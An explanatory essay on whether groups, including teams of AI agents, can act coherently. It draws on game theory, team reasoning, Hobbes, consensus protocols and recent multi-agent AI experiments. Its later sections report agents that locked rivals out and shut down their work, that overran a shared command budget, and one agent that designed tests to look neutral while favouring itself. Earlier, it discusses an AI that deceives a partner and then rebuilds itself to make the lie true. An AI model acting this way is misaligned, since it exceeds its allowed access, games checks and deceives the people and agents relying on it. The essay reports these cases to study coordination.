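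The couple could also recover the whole gain by signing an agreement before either of them knew their own figure. In 1979 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described payments that keep both sides honest in such an agreement. If Ana and Ben share the expected gain equally, then when they sign, each expects to be $83 a month better off. But if Ben later learns that the move is worth nothing to him, he will owe Ana an average of $83 a month even though the move won't happen. He would want to back out, so the agreement removes the cost of hidden information only if something holds him to it.

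### Building the joint agent together

AI systems might avoid these costs in ways that people can't. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two corporations. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each has private information. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have to keep checking that their managers serve the owners. Two AIs could build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it everything they own. They would need to check it only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

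Tim Freeman had suggested a similar method for proving what code an AI runs, which Dai calls secure joint construction. An AI agrees to let a new AI replace it. Both sides watch the construction and confirm that the new AI runs the promised code, and then the old one shuts down and hands over its resources. In a merger, each side might fear handing over its resources first. The builders can therefore program the new AI so that, if only one side hands over its resources, the new AI acts just as that side would have acted.

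Dai's merged AI would average its makers' beliefs as well as their utilities. If the makers disagreed about rain as Ana and Ben do, it would calculate no gain from the rain bet that both want. They would do better to build Critch's machine, which gives more weight to the maker whose forecasts prove more accurate. They could still build it by the same method.

Dai raised secure joint construction in reply to Ngo, who made two objections. The first was that it solves the problem only if the code contains an explicit utility function. If an AI is an uninterpretable neural network, its partner can confirm exactly which network is running and still not know its goals, so there is no known utility function to include in a weighted average.

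Ngo's other objection was that an AI can make a lie come true. Suppose an AI demands extra cake, falsely claiming that it gets very angry without cake. It then rebuilds itself, under full inspection, as an AI that really does get angry. The successor passes the test and bargains from a stronger position. Its goals differ slightly from the original's, but the original may accept that in exchange for the extra cake.

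Dai answered that the merger should depend on each side's original goals, which the other could work out from training records. A superintelligent AI would probably have a good idea of them anyway. Ngo doubts this, because as an AI gets better at detecting deception, its partner will get just as much better at deceiving. Records from when the partner was less capable may not help either, since it is hard to tell a sincere change of goals from a growing skill at hiding them.

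Another participant in the discussion suggested that AIs could develop the ability to let each other inspect them, provided the inspection is mutual. The participant compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place so that, in a false alarm, the spies could report that no attack was coming.

Members might not need to agree to such an exchange. If Ben could prove how much the move to the hills was worth to him, he would do so when the amount was low, to bring down the price. Ana would then take his silence as a sign that the amount was high, so he would also want to prove a middling amount. If Ana could prove her cost too, the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite found would disappear, though the couple would still have to agree on a price.

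Reliable inspection also makes threats more credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs might deploy delegates bound to instructions that others can check. Such delegates could promise to cooperate with anyone who makes the same promise, but two sides could also use them to lock in incompatible demands. If Ben's delegate is bound to vote for the desert unless Ana gives in, and Ana's delegate is bound to a similar threat, both threats may be carried out before Ben or Ana can stop them.

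### Goals that others can read

Dai also worries about agents that can't merge easily. If expected utility maximisers can merge easily, other agents, including humans, will have a reason to become maximisers, either to join the strongest coalition or to defend themselves against it. They may do so before they understand what their utility functions should be.

Ngo replied that merging depends more on whether others can read an agent's goals than on whether it has a utility function. A neural network might maximise expected utility internally and still be impossible to merge with, because nobody can find the function. An agent can also have simple, readable goals without maximising expected utility. Ngo's example was an investor who wants money but dislikes risk, but another commenter pointed out that most such investors do maximise expected utility, often the expected logarithm of their wealth.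 A better example is an investor who compares gambles only by their worst possible result. This investor violates the continuity axiom, but anyone can understand the rule and write it into a contract.

Human institutions fit Ngo's account. Companies can merge fairly easily because most share roughly the same simple goal, to increase their value to shareholders. Royal marriages helped unite Spain because the monarchs' interests stood in for their countries' interests, which would have been much harder to work out. Ngo imagines a small council that controls advanced AI. A dictator could join in return for a seat, while a democracy might hesitate to give its current leader so much power.

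In the royal and dictatorial cases, though, the goals are easy to read because one person's interests have replaced everyone else's. The countries can merge easily only because each is already a dictatorship. Readable goals make merging easier, but groups may then benefit from dropping the aims that are hardest to explain. Ngo hopes that agents will coordinate against this pressure, since few of them would want simpler goals for their own sake.

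### Whether a coalition would last

Cole Wyeth, a researcher in agent foundations, thinks that such coalitions are unstable because the members could choose a leader at random. That leader would then act as a single expected utility maximiser. Ngo answered that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier.

Whether Ngo is right depends on what the members have to decide. If Ana and Ben only had to pick a home, choosing a leader by coin toss would give them an even chance of the coast or the hills, and that lottery lies on the frontier. When they choose a holiday, however, a random leader gives each of them an average of 7, while the lake gives each of them 8.

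The loss can be much larger when there are many decisions. Suppose Ana values getting her way at 10 in the garden and 1 in the kitchen, and Ben the reverse. A leader who decides both gets 11 and leaves the other with nothing, so a coin toss for leader is worth 5.5 to each. If Ana controls the garden and Ben the kitchen, both get 10. This only requires them to leave each other's decisions alone, not to trust each other's promises.

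Ngo concedes that arrangements like this can collapse, just as countries can fall into dictatorship, but says that countries that do tend to lose out to those that don't. Another commenter replied that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century and may lose their advantage once AI can do most people's jobs. History is a weak guide to groups whose members don't depend on one another's work.

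In the earlier essay *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considered what could make agreements binding when nobody enforces them. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Agents might therefore settle on a general habit of keeping commitments, though Ngo presents this as a question for research. The argument applies better to one agent over time than to a couple. Everyone has a future self to worry about, but if Ana has permanent control of the household, she no longer needs Ben to keep his promises.

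The same essay describes how a coalition that survives can still deteriorate. If every member has a say in every decision, the boundaries between their responsibilities wear away and the group works less and less well, which the economist Robin Hanson calls rot. Clear boundaries would help, but someone has to redraw them when circumstances change, and members may not trust a reorganisation from the top.

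Wyeth's broader objection is that a coalition that works well enough looks like a single agent from the outside. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms that specialise in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing, and a casual observer takes it for one jellyfish. But its members all grow from one fertilised egg and can't survive alone, so none gains by cheating the others. Ana and Ben can each do well at the other's expense, so each would want to keep some power before agreeing to act as one.

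## Coherence between players who stay separate

If Ana and Ben each keep some power, each one's best choice may depend on what the other does. Game theory is the study of such choices. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) proposed a test of whether players are coherent as a group, even if they share no goal and sign no agreement. Roughly, they pass if an outside observer can't make a guaranteed profit from the bets they would accept. Nau and McCardle call this joint coherence.

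The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In a domestic version, Ana and Ben are arguing, and each can give way or insist. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them in dollars, with Ana's figure first.

| | Ben gives way | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

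If Ana gives way, she must prefer the top row's payoffs to the bottom row's, given what she expects of Ben. She should therefore accept a bet that pays her the difference and counts only if she gives way. She loses $1 if Ben gives way too (6 instead of 7) and wins $2 if he insists (2 instead of 0). If she insists, she should accept the opposite bet. The same reasoning applies to Ben, who should accept the same two bets on Ana's choice.

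| | Both give way | Only Ana gives way | Only Ben gives way | Both insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bet if she gives way | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's bet if she insists | 0 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Ben's bet if he gives way | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Ben's bet if he insists | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

Before Ana and Ben play, the observer picks a stake of zero or more for each bet. An outcome is jointly incoherent if, for some choice of stakes, the observer wins money in that outcome and can't lose money in any other. Otherwise it is jointly coherent.

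### One set of probabilities, several utility functions

Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome of a game is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it a positive probability. A correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, is a set of probabilities for the game's outcomes. Suppose someone draws an outcome using those probabilities and privately tells each player their own part in it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by doing something else while the others play their parts.

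In Chicken, one such signal gives a probability of 1/3 to each outcome except the one where both insist. If Ana's signal is to insist, she knows Ben will give way, so she gets 7 by insisting and would get 6 by giving way. If her signal is to give way, Ben is equally likely to give way or insist, so she expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by giving way and 7/2 = 3.5 by insisting. The same is true of Ben, so both follow the signal, and each gets an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

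With these probabilities, each of the four bets in the table has an average value of 1/3 to the player who accepts it. In general, a signal is worth following exactly when none of the bets has a negative average. This explains half of the theorem. If no single bet has a negative average, no combination of them does either. But a combination that never pays the players, and loses them money in an outcome with positive probability, would have a negative average, so the observer can't have one.

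The other half is that if the observer has no such combination, suitable probabilities must exist. It relies on the same geometry as the argument for a merged agent. The slope of a line touching a convex shape, which gave the weights on the members' utilities in that argument, here gives the probabilities of the outcomes. A jointly coherent group acts as if its members shared one set of probabilities about what they will do, while each member keeps a separate utility function.

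Every game with finitely many moves has at least one jointly coherent outcome. In Chicken, all four outcomes are jointly coherent, even the one where both players insist. If Ana and Ben each give way with probability 2/3, independently of each other, neither can do better by changing strategy, and they both insist one time in nine.

The test is stricter in games where players try to outguess each other. Nau and McCardle take the following example from the economist Douglas Bernheim.

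| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Ana, who chooses the row, would play top if she expected Ben to play right, and bottom if she expected him to play left. Ben would play left if he expected Ana to play top, and right if he expected her to play bottom. Each of these moves makes sense given some belief about the other player, so neither Ana nor Ben is irrational alone. But whenever both make such moves, one of them has guessed wrong. The observer can choose stakes that win $3 if both try to outguess each other and $1 if only one does, so the only jointly coherent outcome is middle and centre together.

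Different weather forecasts expose Ana and Ben to the same kind of loss. If Ana thinks rain is 90% likely and Ben thinks it is 10% likely, an outsider can sell each of them a ticket for 80 cents. Ana's pays $1 if it rains, and Ben's pays $1 if it stays dry. Both think they have a bargain, but the outsider collects $1.60 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

They can protect themselves by betting with each other first. Their bets in the prediction market leave Ana nine times as rich in rain as in dry weather, and Ben the reverse. Ana still thinks rain is 90% likely, but if her utility is the logarithm of her money, an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to her in dry weather, when she would have less money. She therefore won't pay more than 50 cents for another ticket on rain, and Ben won't pay more than 50 cents for another ticket on dry weather. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities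 in Non-cooperative Games*, proves a version of the theorem for players who dislike risk, in which betting odds like these take the place of beliefs. People who disagree can thus become coherent as a group by trading until they accept the same odds, even if those odds match none of their beliefs.

### Whether the signal is a hidden sovereign

Ana and Ben can produce the private signal for Chicken themselves, without a ruler telling them what to do. They shuffle three cards, two marked "give way" and one marked "insist", and each takes one without showing it. The three possible deals are equally likely. Unlike a sovereign's orders, the cards need no enforcement, because Ana and Ben each do best by following them.

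The cards have to stay private. If both held "give way" and Ana could see Ben's card, she would insist and get 7. They could avoid this problem by tossing a coin publicly and letting the winner insist, but each would then average only 4.5.

Players can sometimes arrange the necessary secrecy by talking. Nau and McCardle describe a three-player game in which players who choose independently can't expect more than 1 each in equilibrium. If Cleo announces her move, and Ana and Ben then go away and privately choose together between two pairs of moves, all three get 2. If Cleo knew which pair they had chosen, she could switch to another move and get 3, leaving one of them with nothing. But as long as she thinks each pair has at least a one in three chance of being chosen, she does best by making the move she announced. In Moreno and Wooders's *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination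 in Noncooperative Games*, people who talked freely before playing a simple game coordinated and correlated their moves, contrary to what independent play would predict.

Someone still has to choose the signal. "Ana always insists" is also a correlated equilibrium, and it gives her 7 and Ben 2. Whoever marks the cards therefore has a power like that of whoever sets the order of votes. This power is limited, because no signal that treats Ana and Ben equally can give them more than 5.25 each. They get 5.25 when both give way half the time and each insists alone a quarter of the time. If both gave way more often, a player told to give way would do better by insisting. A sovereign who could enforce an agreement that both always give way would get them 6 each.

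Following the cards doesn't turn the couple into one agent either. A merged agent willing to accept all three outcomes would have to like them equally. By the independence axiom, it would also have to like both giving way as much as a coin toss over who insists. But Ana and Ben both prefer the outcome where both give way, since it is worth 6 to each of them and the coin toss is worth 4.5, so no merged agent that respects the Pareto condition would leave the choice to the cards.

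### The sure gains that joint coherence ignores

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. In *Coherent Cooperation*, Nau (2006) compares it with a game he calls a "non-dilemma". Ana's payoff again comes first.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Non-dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Only Ana cooperates | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Ben cooperates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
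| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ana gets $1 more by defecting, whatever Ben does. If she cooperates, her choice implies a bet that is certain to lose her $1. The same goes for Ben, so the observer can win $1 without risk from anyone who cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore the only jointly coherent outcome, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Nau explains that the bets show only how each player's own move affects that player's payoff, not how much Ana would gain if Ben changed his move. In the non-dilemma, defecting also earns each player an extra $1 whatever the other does, so the observer sees the same bets, even though defection is best for both players in that game.

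Calling the cooperators exploitable is also a little odd. If Ana and Ben cooperate and each pay the observer $1, they still have $3 each, while the coherent pair have $1 each.

Hi-Lo shows the opposite failure. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. If both choose low, each would lose by switching alone, so the observer can't profit and the outcome is jointly coherent, even though both players would prefer to match on high. So neither joint coherence nor taking sure gains guarantees the other.

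The difference comes from judging one player's move at a time. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) describes a related test by the economists John Hillas, Elon Kohlberg and John Pratt, in which an observer watches people play a game repeatedly. Their play settles into a correlated equilibrium exactly when the observer can't use past play to give any one player helpful advice. If a pair always choose low, the observer has no useful advice for Ana alone, but could help both players by telling them to switch together.

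Moreno and Wooders (1996) allow for such joint switches in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*. They look for correlated strategies that no coalition can profitably abandon for a plan its members would stick to without a binding agreement. This requirement rules out the worse match in Hi-Lo, because once Ana and Ben have agreed to choose high, neither wants to back out. It doesn't rule out mutual defection, because each player would break an agreement to cooperate.

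Nau makes cooperation coherent by adding a conditional contract, following the game theorist Roger Myerson. Each player seals a move in an envelope and says yes or no to a proposed outcome. If both say yes, a mediator carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the sealed moves count. If Ana and Ben both say yes to mutual cooperation and both seal "defect" as the fallback, neither gains by saying no. Mutual defection without a contract is still coherent, so the test allows them to gain from cooperating but doesn't require it. Contracts can even make a bad deal coherent. In the non-dilemma, where cooperating hurts the other player, Ana and Ben could agree to take 1 each if both threatened to cooperate.

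### Asking what we should do

Real people often do better than these tests require. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) report that typically 40% to 50% of people cooperate when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously and for money. In Hi-Lo, the overwhelming majority choose high.

Standard game theory can't explain even the second result by assuming that the players are rational. Ana should choose high if she expects Ben to choose high, and low if she expects him to choose low. She can't work out which to expect just from knowing that Ben is rational, because his best choice depends on what he expects of her. Caring more about each other wouldn't help, since their payoffs are already identical.

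Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed the theory of team reasoning to deal with this problem. Instead of asking "What should I do?", each player asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of moves for the team, and plays their own part in it. In Gold and Sugden's simplest version, Ana can conclude that she should choose high if three things are common knowledge:

1. She and Ben both think of the pair as one unit that acts.
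2. Both want the team's payoff to be as high as possible.
3. Both choosing high is the only combination that achieves this.

The same reasoning leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the team values mutual cooperation most. The way the members reason unites them as a team. In one sense the pair becomes a new agent, because the members treat it as the agent, but only for as long as they think this way. Gold and Sugden treat individual reasoning as the special case of a team with one member.

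Whether this agent has a utility function depends on whose theory one accepts. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning* that Bacharach gave the team a payoff function that satisfies the Pareto condition, and that many writers use the average of the members' payoffs. A team that maximises the average has the same goal as a merged agent that weights the members equally, though each member still carries out their own part. If a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma got 9 instead of 5, the average would be highest when one player cooperated and the other defected, so the team would have one member sacrifice their own payoff.

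Sugden rejects such sacrifices. He sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, in which each player must get more than they could have guaranteed themselves. Ana can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so she wouldn't join a plan that leaves her with 0. She also needs some assurance that Ben is reasoning the same way. Bacharach, by contrast, sees team reasoning as a psychological process that features of the situation can trigger, and his team reasoners may pursue the group's goal even when some members don't.

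The main objection is that nothing shows why a rational person should start asking the team's question. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Ana should act as part of a group whenever this achieves her goals better than acting alone. But this answer judges the team by Ana's individual goals, and Gold asks why those should have priority once groups can be agents too. She concludes that if team reasoning is rational, it doesn't seem to be rational merely as a means to some goal. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* adds that replacing individual payoffs with collective ones abandons the principle that players choose what is best for themselves.

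These objections matter little in Hi-Lo, where the best combination for the team is also the best for each player. They matter much more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Ana would do best if Ben reasoned as a team member and she didn't.

### Shared plans and joint commitments

Other philosophers try to explain acting together through intentions. Suppose Ana and Ben intend to paint their cottage together. In Michael Bratman's account, quoted in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, each intends that they paint it, and that they do so through both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together. Ana doesn't share the intention if she means to lock Ben out and paint the cottage alone. But they can share it for different reasons. She may want to cheer the place up while he only wants to keep out the damp. Their interlocking plans unite them without creating a further agent,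 because the group exists only in what each of them intends.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, object that the basic versions of such accounts make every Nash equilibrium the result of a collective intention, even when nobody is cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing their own move alone. In Chicken, for example, Ana may insist because she is sure that Ben will give way, and he may give way because he is sure that she will insist. Their plans fit together, but they are hardly acting as a team. An added condition can exclude such cases, but Gold and Sugden find the proposed conditions arbitrary or problematic. They think the difference lies in how people form their intentions, with collective intentions coming from team reasoning.

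Margaret Gilbert describes a stronger tie between members of a group. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". If Ana loses interest halfway through the painting, she can't end the commitment by herself, and Ben has a right to complain if she walks off. They must act as far as possible like a single agent, but only for this purpose. Their joint commitment to paint the cottage doesn't give them a shared ranking of the coast and the hills, or a utility function as a couple.

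Elisabeth Pacherie objects in *Intentional joint agency* (2013) that accounts of shared intention typically require people to reason about each other's minds in sophisticated ways, while young children seem to act together on purpose long before they can do that. She proposes a simpler account based on Bacharach's idea of team reasoning. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the greater difficulty with Gilbert's account is that people can break their obligations. If Ana defects after a joint commitment to cooperate, Ben has a justified complaint, but he still gets a payoff of 0.

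### Arbitrage that needs more than one person

A recent theory in financial mathematics assumes that members of a group can make binding commitments. In finance, arbitrage means a trade that costs nothing, can't lose money and might make some. *Collective Arbitrage and the Value of Cooperation* (Biagini, Doldi and colleagues, 2023) studies people who have access to different markets and can also agree on payments to each other. In its example, two traders, Ana and Ben, can each place one bet on rain for free.

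| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's bet | −5 | +5 |
| Ben's bet | +10 | −2 |
| Payment from Ben to Ana | +5 | −2 |
| Ana ends up with | 0 | 3 |
| Ben ends up with | 5 | 0 |

Ana's market implies a 50% chance of rain and Ben's implies one in six. Neither can make a riskless profit alone, since each market has consistent prices. But Ben could agree to pay Ana $5 if it rains, and she could agree to pay him $2 if it stays dry. Each can then trade in their own market so that neither can lose and each has a chance of gaining, which is called a collective arbitrage.

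Joint coherence is about whether an outsider can profit from the group, while collective arbitrage is about whether the group can profit from the markets around it. Joint coherence requires one set of probabilities for the whole group, whereas Biagini and colleagues prove that a market offers no collective arbitrage when there is a suitable set of probabilities for each trader. Each trader's set must fit the prices in their own market, and no permitted exchange may have a positive total value when each trader's part is valued using that trader's set. The sets must all be the same if the traders may make any exchange they like, but they can differ freely if the traders may exchange only fixed sums.

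Members who leave a collective arbitrage unused fail the middle standard of coherence, because they pass up a sure gain. But using every such opportunity isn't enough to meet it. Doldi, Frittelli and Maggis (2026) show in *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* that traders may still be able to benefit from an exchange that carries some risk. Their test uses the odds at which each trader would accept one more small bet after investing as well as possible alone. Under their assumptions, an exchange that makes everyone better off exists exactly when some permitted exchange has a positive total value at those odds.

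The weather bets illustrate this condition. When Ana and Ben have $100 each and no bets yet, Ana values $1 in rain at 90 cents and $1 in dry weather at 10 cents, and Ben does the reverse. If he promises her $1 in rain and she promises him $1 in dry weather, the exchange is worth 80 cents to each of them. Once they have bet enough that each values $1 in rain and $1 in dry weather equally, no further exchange can help them both.

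All these gains depend on both people paying what they owe. In the collective arbitrage, if Ben kept Ana's $5 after rain, he would have $10 and she would be down $5. Biagini and colleagues assume a binding agreement and suggest that traders might cooperate out of self-interest or because a parent company or regulator makes them.

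## What can replace a central authority

Ana and Ben's agreement to pool their bets on rain is the kind of promise that Thomas Hobbes thought only a sovereign could make safe. He also thought that people need a sovereign to be one group. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a multitude becomes one person only when one man or one assembly represents it with every member's consent. Even then, the members are still many, because the unity belongs to their representative.

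When the representative is an assembly, Hobbes lets the majority speak for it. But majorities can contradict each other, as Ana, Ben and Cleo's did about where to live. Hobbes rejects vetoes because, he argues, an assembly in which each member can block all the others often becomes "a mute person" when most is at stake, and is unfit to govern in wartime.

In the next chapter, *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes explains why a multitude needs a representative. People who follow their own judgement disagree about how to use their combined strength, so they hinder one another. They also can't rely on each other's promises, because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". An alliance for a single battle won't last, because the allies' interests divide them after they win. Hobbes concludes that everyone must agree with everyone else to give their power to one ruler or assembly strong enough to frighten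 them into keeping the peace.

Hobbes knew that bees and ants manage without a central authority. He argued that a bee's private good is the same as the good of the hive, whereas people compete for honour, and many believe they could govern better than whoever is in charge. In decision theory terms, the bees share a utility function, so they have no conflict for a sovereign to settle.

Hobbes's sovereign gives the group a common judgement and makes its members keep their word. A group can need one without the other. Ana and Ben may trust each other completely and still make clashing plans for Saturday, or they may know each other's plans perfectly and still cheat.

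### What no member can see

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) studies how a team can fail even when every member acts sensibly on what they know. The paper is about teams of AI agents, but its main theorem applies to any group.

Suppose Ana comes home to an empty dog bowl. Either Ben forgot to feed the dog, or he fed it and it ate everything. If the dog needs exactly one meal, Ana should fill the bowl in the first case and leave it empty in the second, so no rule based on the bowl alone can be right in both. If a biscuit would be fine in either case, she can safely give the dog one. Heng proves that, in general, a rule for acting on observations can always be right if and only if, for every possible observation, all the situations that would produce it share at least one right action.

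Guessing helps only a little. If k situations look alike and no action is right in more than one of them, the chances of choosing the right action in each add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation the chance is at most 1/k.

Conferring won't help a group whose members all lack the same information. Heng tested this with an AI model that read a log of sixty changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. When the log included the last change, the model was right in all 40 tasks. When Heng hid that change, three histories fitted the log, and the model was right in 12 to 17 tasks, about as many as by guessing. Longer reasoning, a second agent to check the answer and a vote over five attempts made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that gave the current version brought the score back to 40.

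A sovereign has the same problem. If Ana ran the household, she would still have to ask Ben whether the dog had eaten, and she can ask him without being in charge. The members need to pool what they know, and they may fail to do so. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four AI agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the better one. Groups built on the model Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This is better evidence for Hobbes's "one judgement" than Heng's theorem is, but the single agent did well because it had all the facts, and it needed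 no power over anyone to use them.

### Agreements that fail around a loop

Members can also have all the information they need, but in pieces that are inconsistent when combined. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can each take either of two trains to a wedding. Ana and Ben agree to take the same train, and so do Ben and Cleo. Ana and Cleo agree to take different trains, so that one of them arrives early. They could keep any two of these agreements, but not all three.

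Checking the agreements two at a time doesn't reveal the problem. Each agreement on its own lets each person in it take either train, so no two agreements conflict over the person they share. Condorcet's voting cycle has the same form. Any two of the household's majority preferences are consistent with some ranking of the three homes, but no ranking is consistent with all three preferences.

Heng draws on a theorem that Catriel Beeri and other database researchers published in 1983. Pairwise checks are always enough if the overlaps between members form a tree (a network without loops), but they can fail if there is a loop. If Ana and Cleo had no agreement, Ana could pick a train, Ben could follow her, and Cleo could follow Ben. Ben and Cleo would each have to fit in with only one person who had already chosen, whereas the last person in a loop has to fit in with two. Checking larger sets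 of agreements doesn't solve this in general. If ten people form a ring, and nine neighbouring pairs agree to take the same train while the tenth pair agree to take different ones, any nine of the agreements are compatible but all ten together are not.

Members can find such a conflict without a central authority if they follow the whole chain. Ana tells Ben she will take the early train, Ben tells Cleo that he must take it too, and Cleo tells Ana that she must as well, which breaks their agreement. Deciding who should give way is harder. In another of Heng's studies, AI agents matched terms that meant the same thing in different catalogues, and each agent saw only one pair. In 9 of 40 tasks, the combined results implied that two different terms in the same catalogue meant the same thing. Pairwise checks missed all nine conflicts, which a check of the whole network found. But when the system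 reported a conflict to the agents involved, each gave up its own link. They removed 47 links in total, though one per conflict would have been enough, and the average quality of the matching fell slightly. A coordinator could have prevented this, but so could a rule, set in advance, about which agent gives up its link first.

### A budget that belongs to no one

Suppose Ana and Ben have $10 left in a joint account. Each checks the balance, sees $10 and spends $6. The account could cover either purchase, but together they overdraw it by $2.

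Heng studied a similar failure with TeamBench, a set of tests for AI teams whose members have separate roles. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Heng ran each arrangement five times, always with the same model.

| Arrangement | Runs that broke the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that could see the running total | 4 of 5 | 29 in the median run |
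| System refused any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 | 20 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | 20 at most |

Enforcing the limit didn't reduce the teams' average progress, which, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 without enforcement and 0.87 with it. Teams with quotas reached 0.96, but they also worked under a looser sign-off rule, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

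Heng concludes that every limit shared by several agents needs an owner, and that showing everyone the total doesn't provide one. A visible balance can't stop Ana and Ben from spending at the same moment. But a team that used 29 commands must have kept going well after the total passed 20. Its members knew the total but didn't stop, so the study is at least as much about enforcement as about knowledge.

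The owner that stopped them only kept count and did not judge which commands were worth running, so it resembled the court that holds Ana to her promise more than a ruler who chooses the couple's home. It also had to count the same total that the test scored. In an earlier set of runs, Heng's system guarded a different total, and the guarded teams did no better than the others.

Quotas can work without anyone watching the total. If Ana and Ben each get $5, they can't exceed their shared limit unless one of them exceeds their own quota. Heng points out that this is less flexible, because neither can use what the other leaves unspent. Allowing transfers would fix that. If Ana gives Ben $2 of her quota, the total stays the same, and in a larger group nobody else would need to know. A shared limit therefore needs an owner only in a weak sense. Someone has to divide it up, which the members can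 do by bargaining, and something has to hold each member to their share. In Heng's study, the system both divided the limit and enforced the shares.

### Agreement without a leader

Members who don't want one body to keep the count can each keep a copy. Suppose five people share a limit of 20 purchases. Each keeps a list with 20 numbered lines and writes at most one purchase on each line. A purchase is valid only if at least three people have written it on the same line. Any two sets of three people have a member in common, so two purchases can't both be valid on the same line. The group therefore never exceeds its limit, even though no one is in charge.

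This keeps the lists safe but doesn't guarantee progress. If two members write down one purchase, two write down another and the fifth is silent, neither purchase has three supporters. The members then need further rounds, with rules that protect any purchase that may already have won. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure a consensus protocol.

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no consensus protocol can guarantee a decision if messages may take any length of time, the members use no randomness, and even one member might stop working without warning. The other members can't tell whether a silent member is slow or has stopped working. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, they may miss a message that would have changed the decision. In the proof, the group starts in a position from which either decision is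 possible, and an unlucky order of messages can always keep it in such a position.

The limit is less severe in practice. If members toss coins to break deadlocks, the chance that they stay undecided forever can fall to zero. Many systems instead assume that messages will eventually arrive within some time limit. They often appoint a temporary leader, whom the others replace if the leader stops responding. Groups can also let members keep changing their minds, as long as they all end up agreeing. But then nobody ever knows for certain that the group has finished, which is a problem for someone waiting for a group decision before spending money.

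None of this is an argument for a sovereign. A group that depends on one permanent ruler can't decide anything once the ruler stops deciding, and its members also can't tell whether a silent ruler is slow or dead. Hobbes's better point is that the five people must follow the rules. If some of them may lie, and nobody can prove to the others who wrote what, more than two-thirds of the group must be honest to guarantee agreement.

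### Naming a chief executive

Putting one member in charge is the most familiar remedy for poor coordination. Anthropic tried it with teams of up to 80 AI agents, which had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. It told some teams only to organise themselves and work together, and gave others a list of roles to fill, such as programming, art direction and play-testing. In the remaining teams, it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from that agent. Anthropic found that the choice of instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a speed that didn't suit people.

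The underlying model affected how the agents worked together. Agents built on two older models edited the same files and then abandoned much of the conflicting work. Agents built on most of the newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents built on the newest model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and finished most of what they started.

This is weak evidence against Hobbes. When every game goes badly, the benefit of a better way of organising the team is hard to see. The chief executive also had authority in name only. The instructions told the others to obey, but Anthropic doesn't describe any power to enforce this, or any information that only the chief executive had.

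Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to Hobbes's state of war. Three agents, each unaware of the others, had to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the machine and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. With two older models, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent winning by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had locked the others out before letting them back in.

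The agents that resolved their conflicts had no central authority, though many asked a human to step in. In several runs, they agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest, and the agents with slower versions gave up their own assignments. One agent had worked out beforehand which tests would look neutral but favour its own programming language.

### Threats in place of a sword

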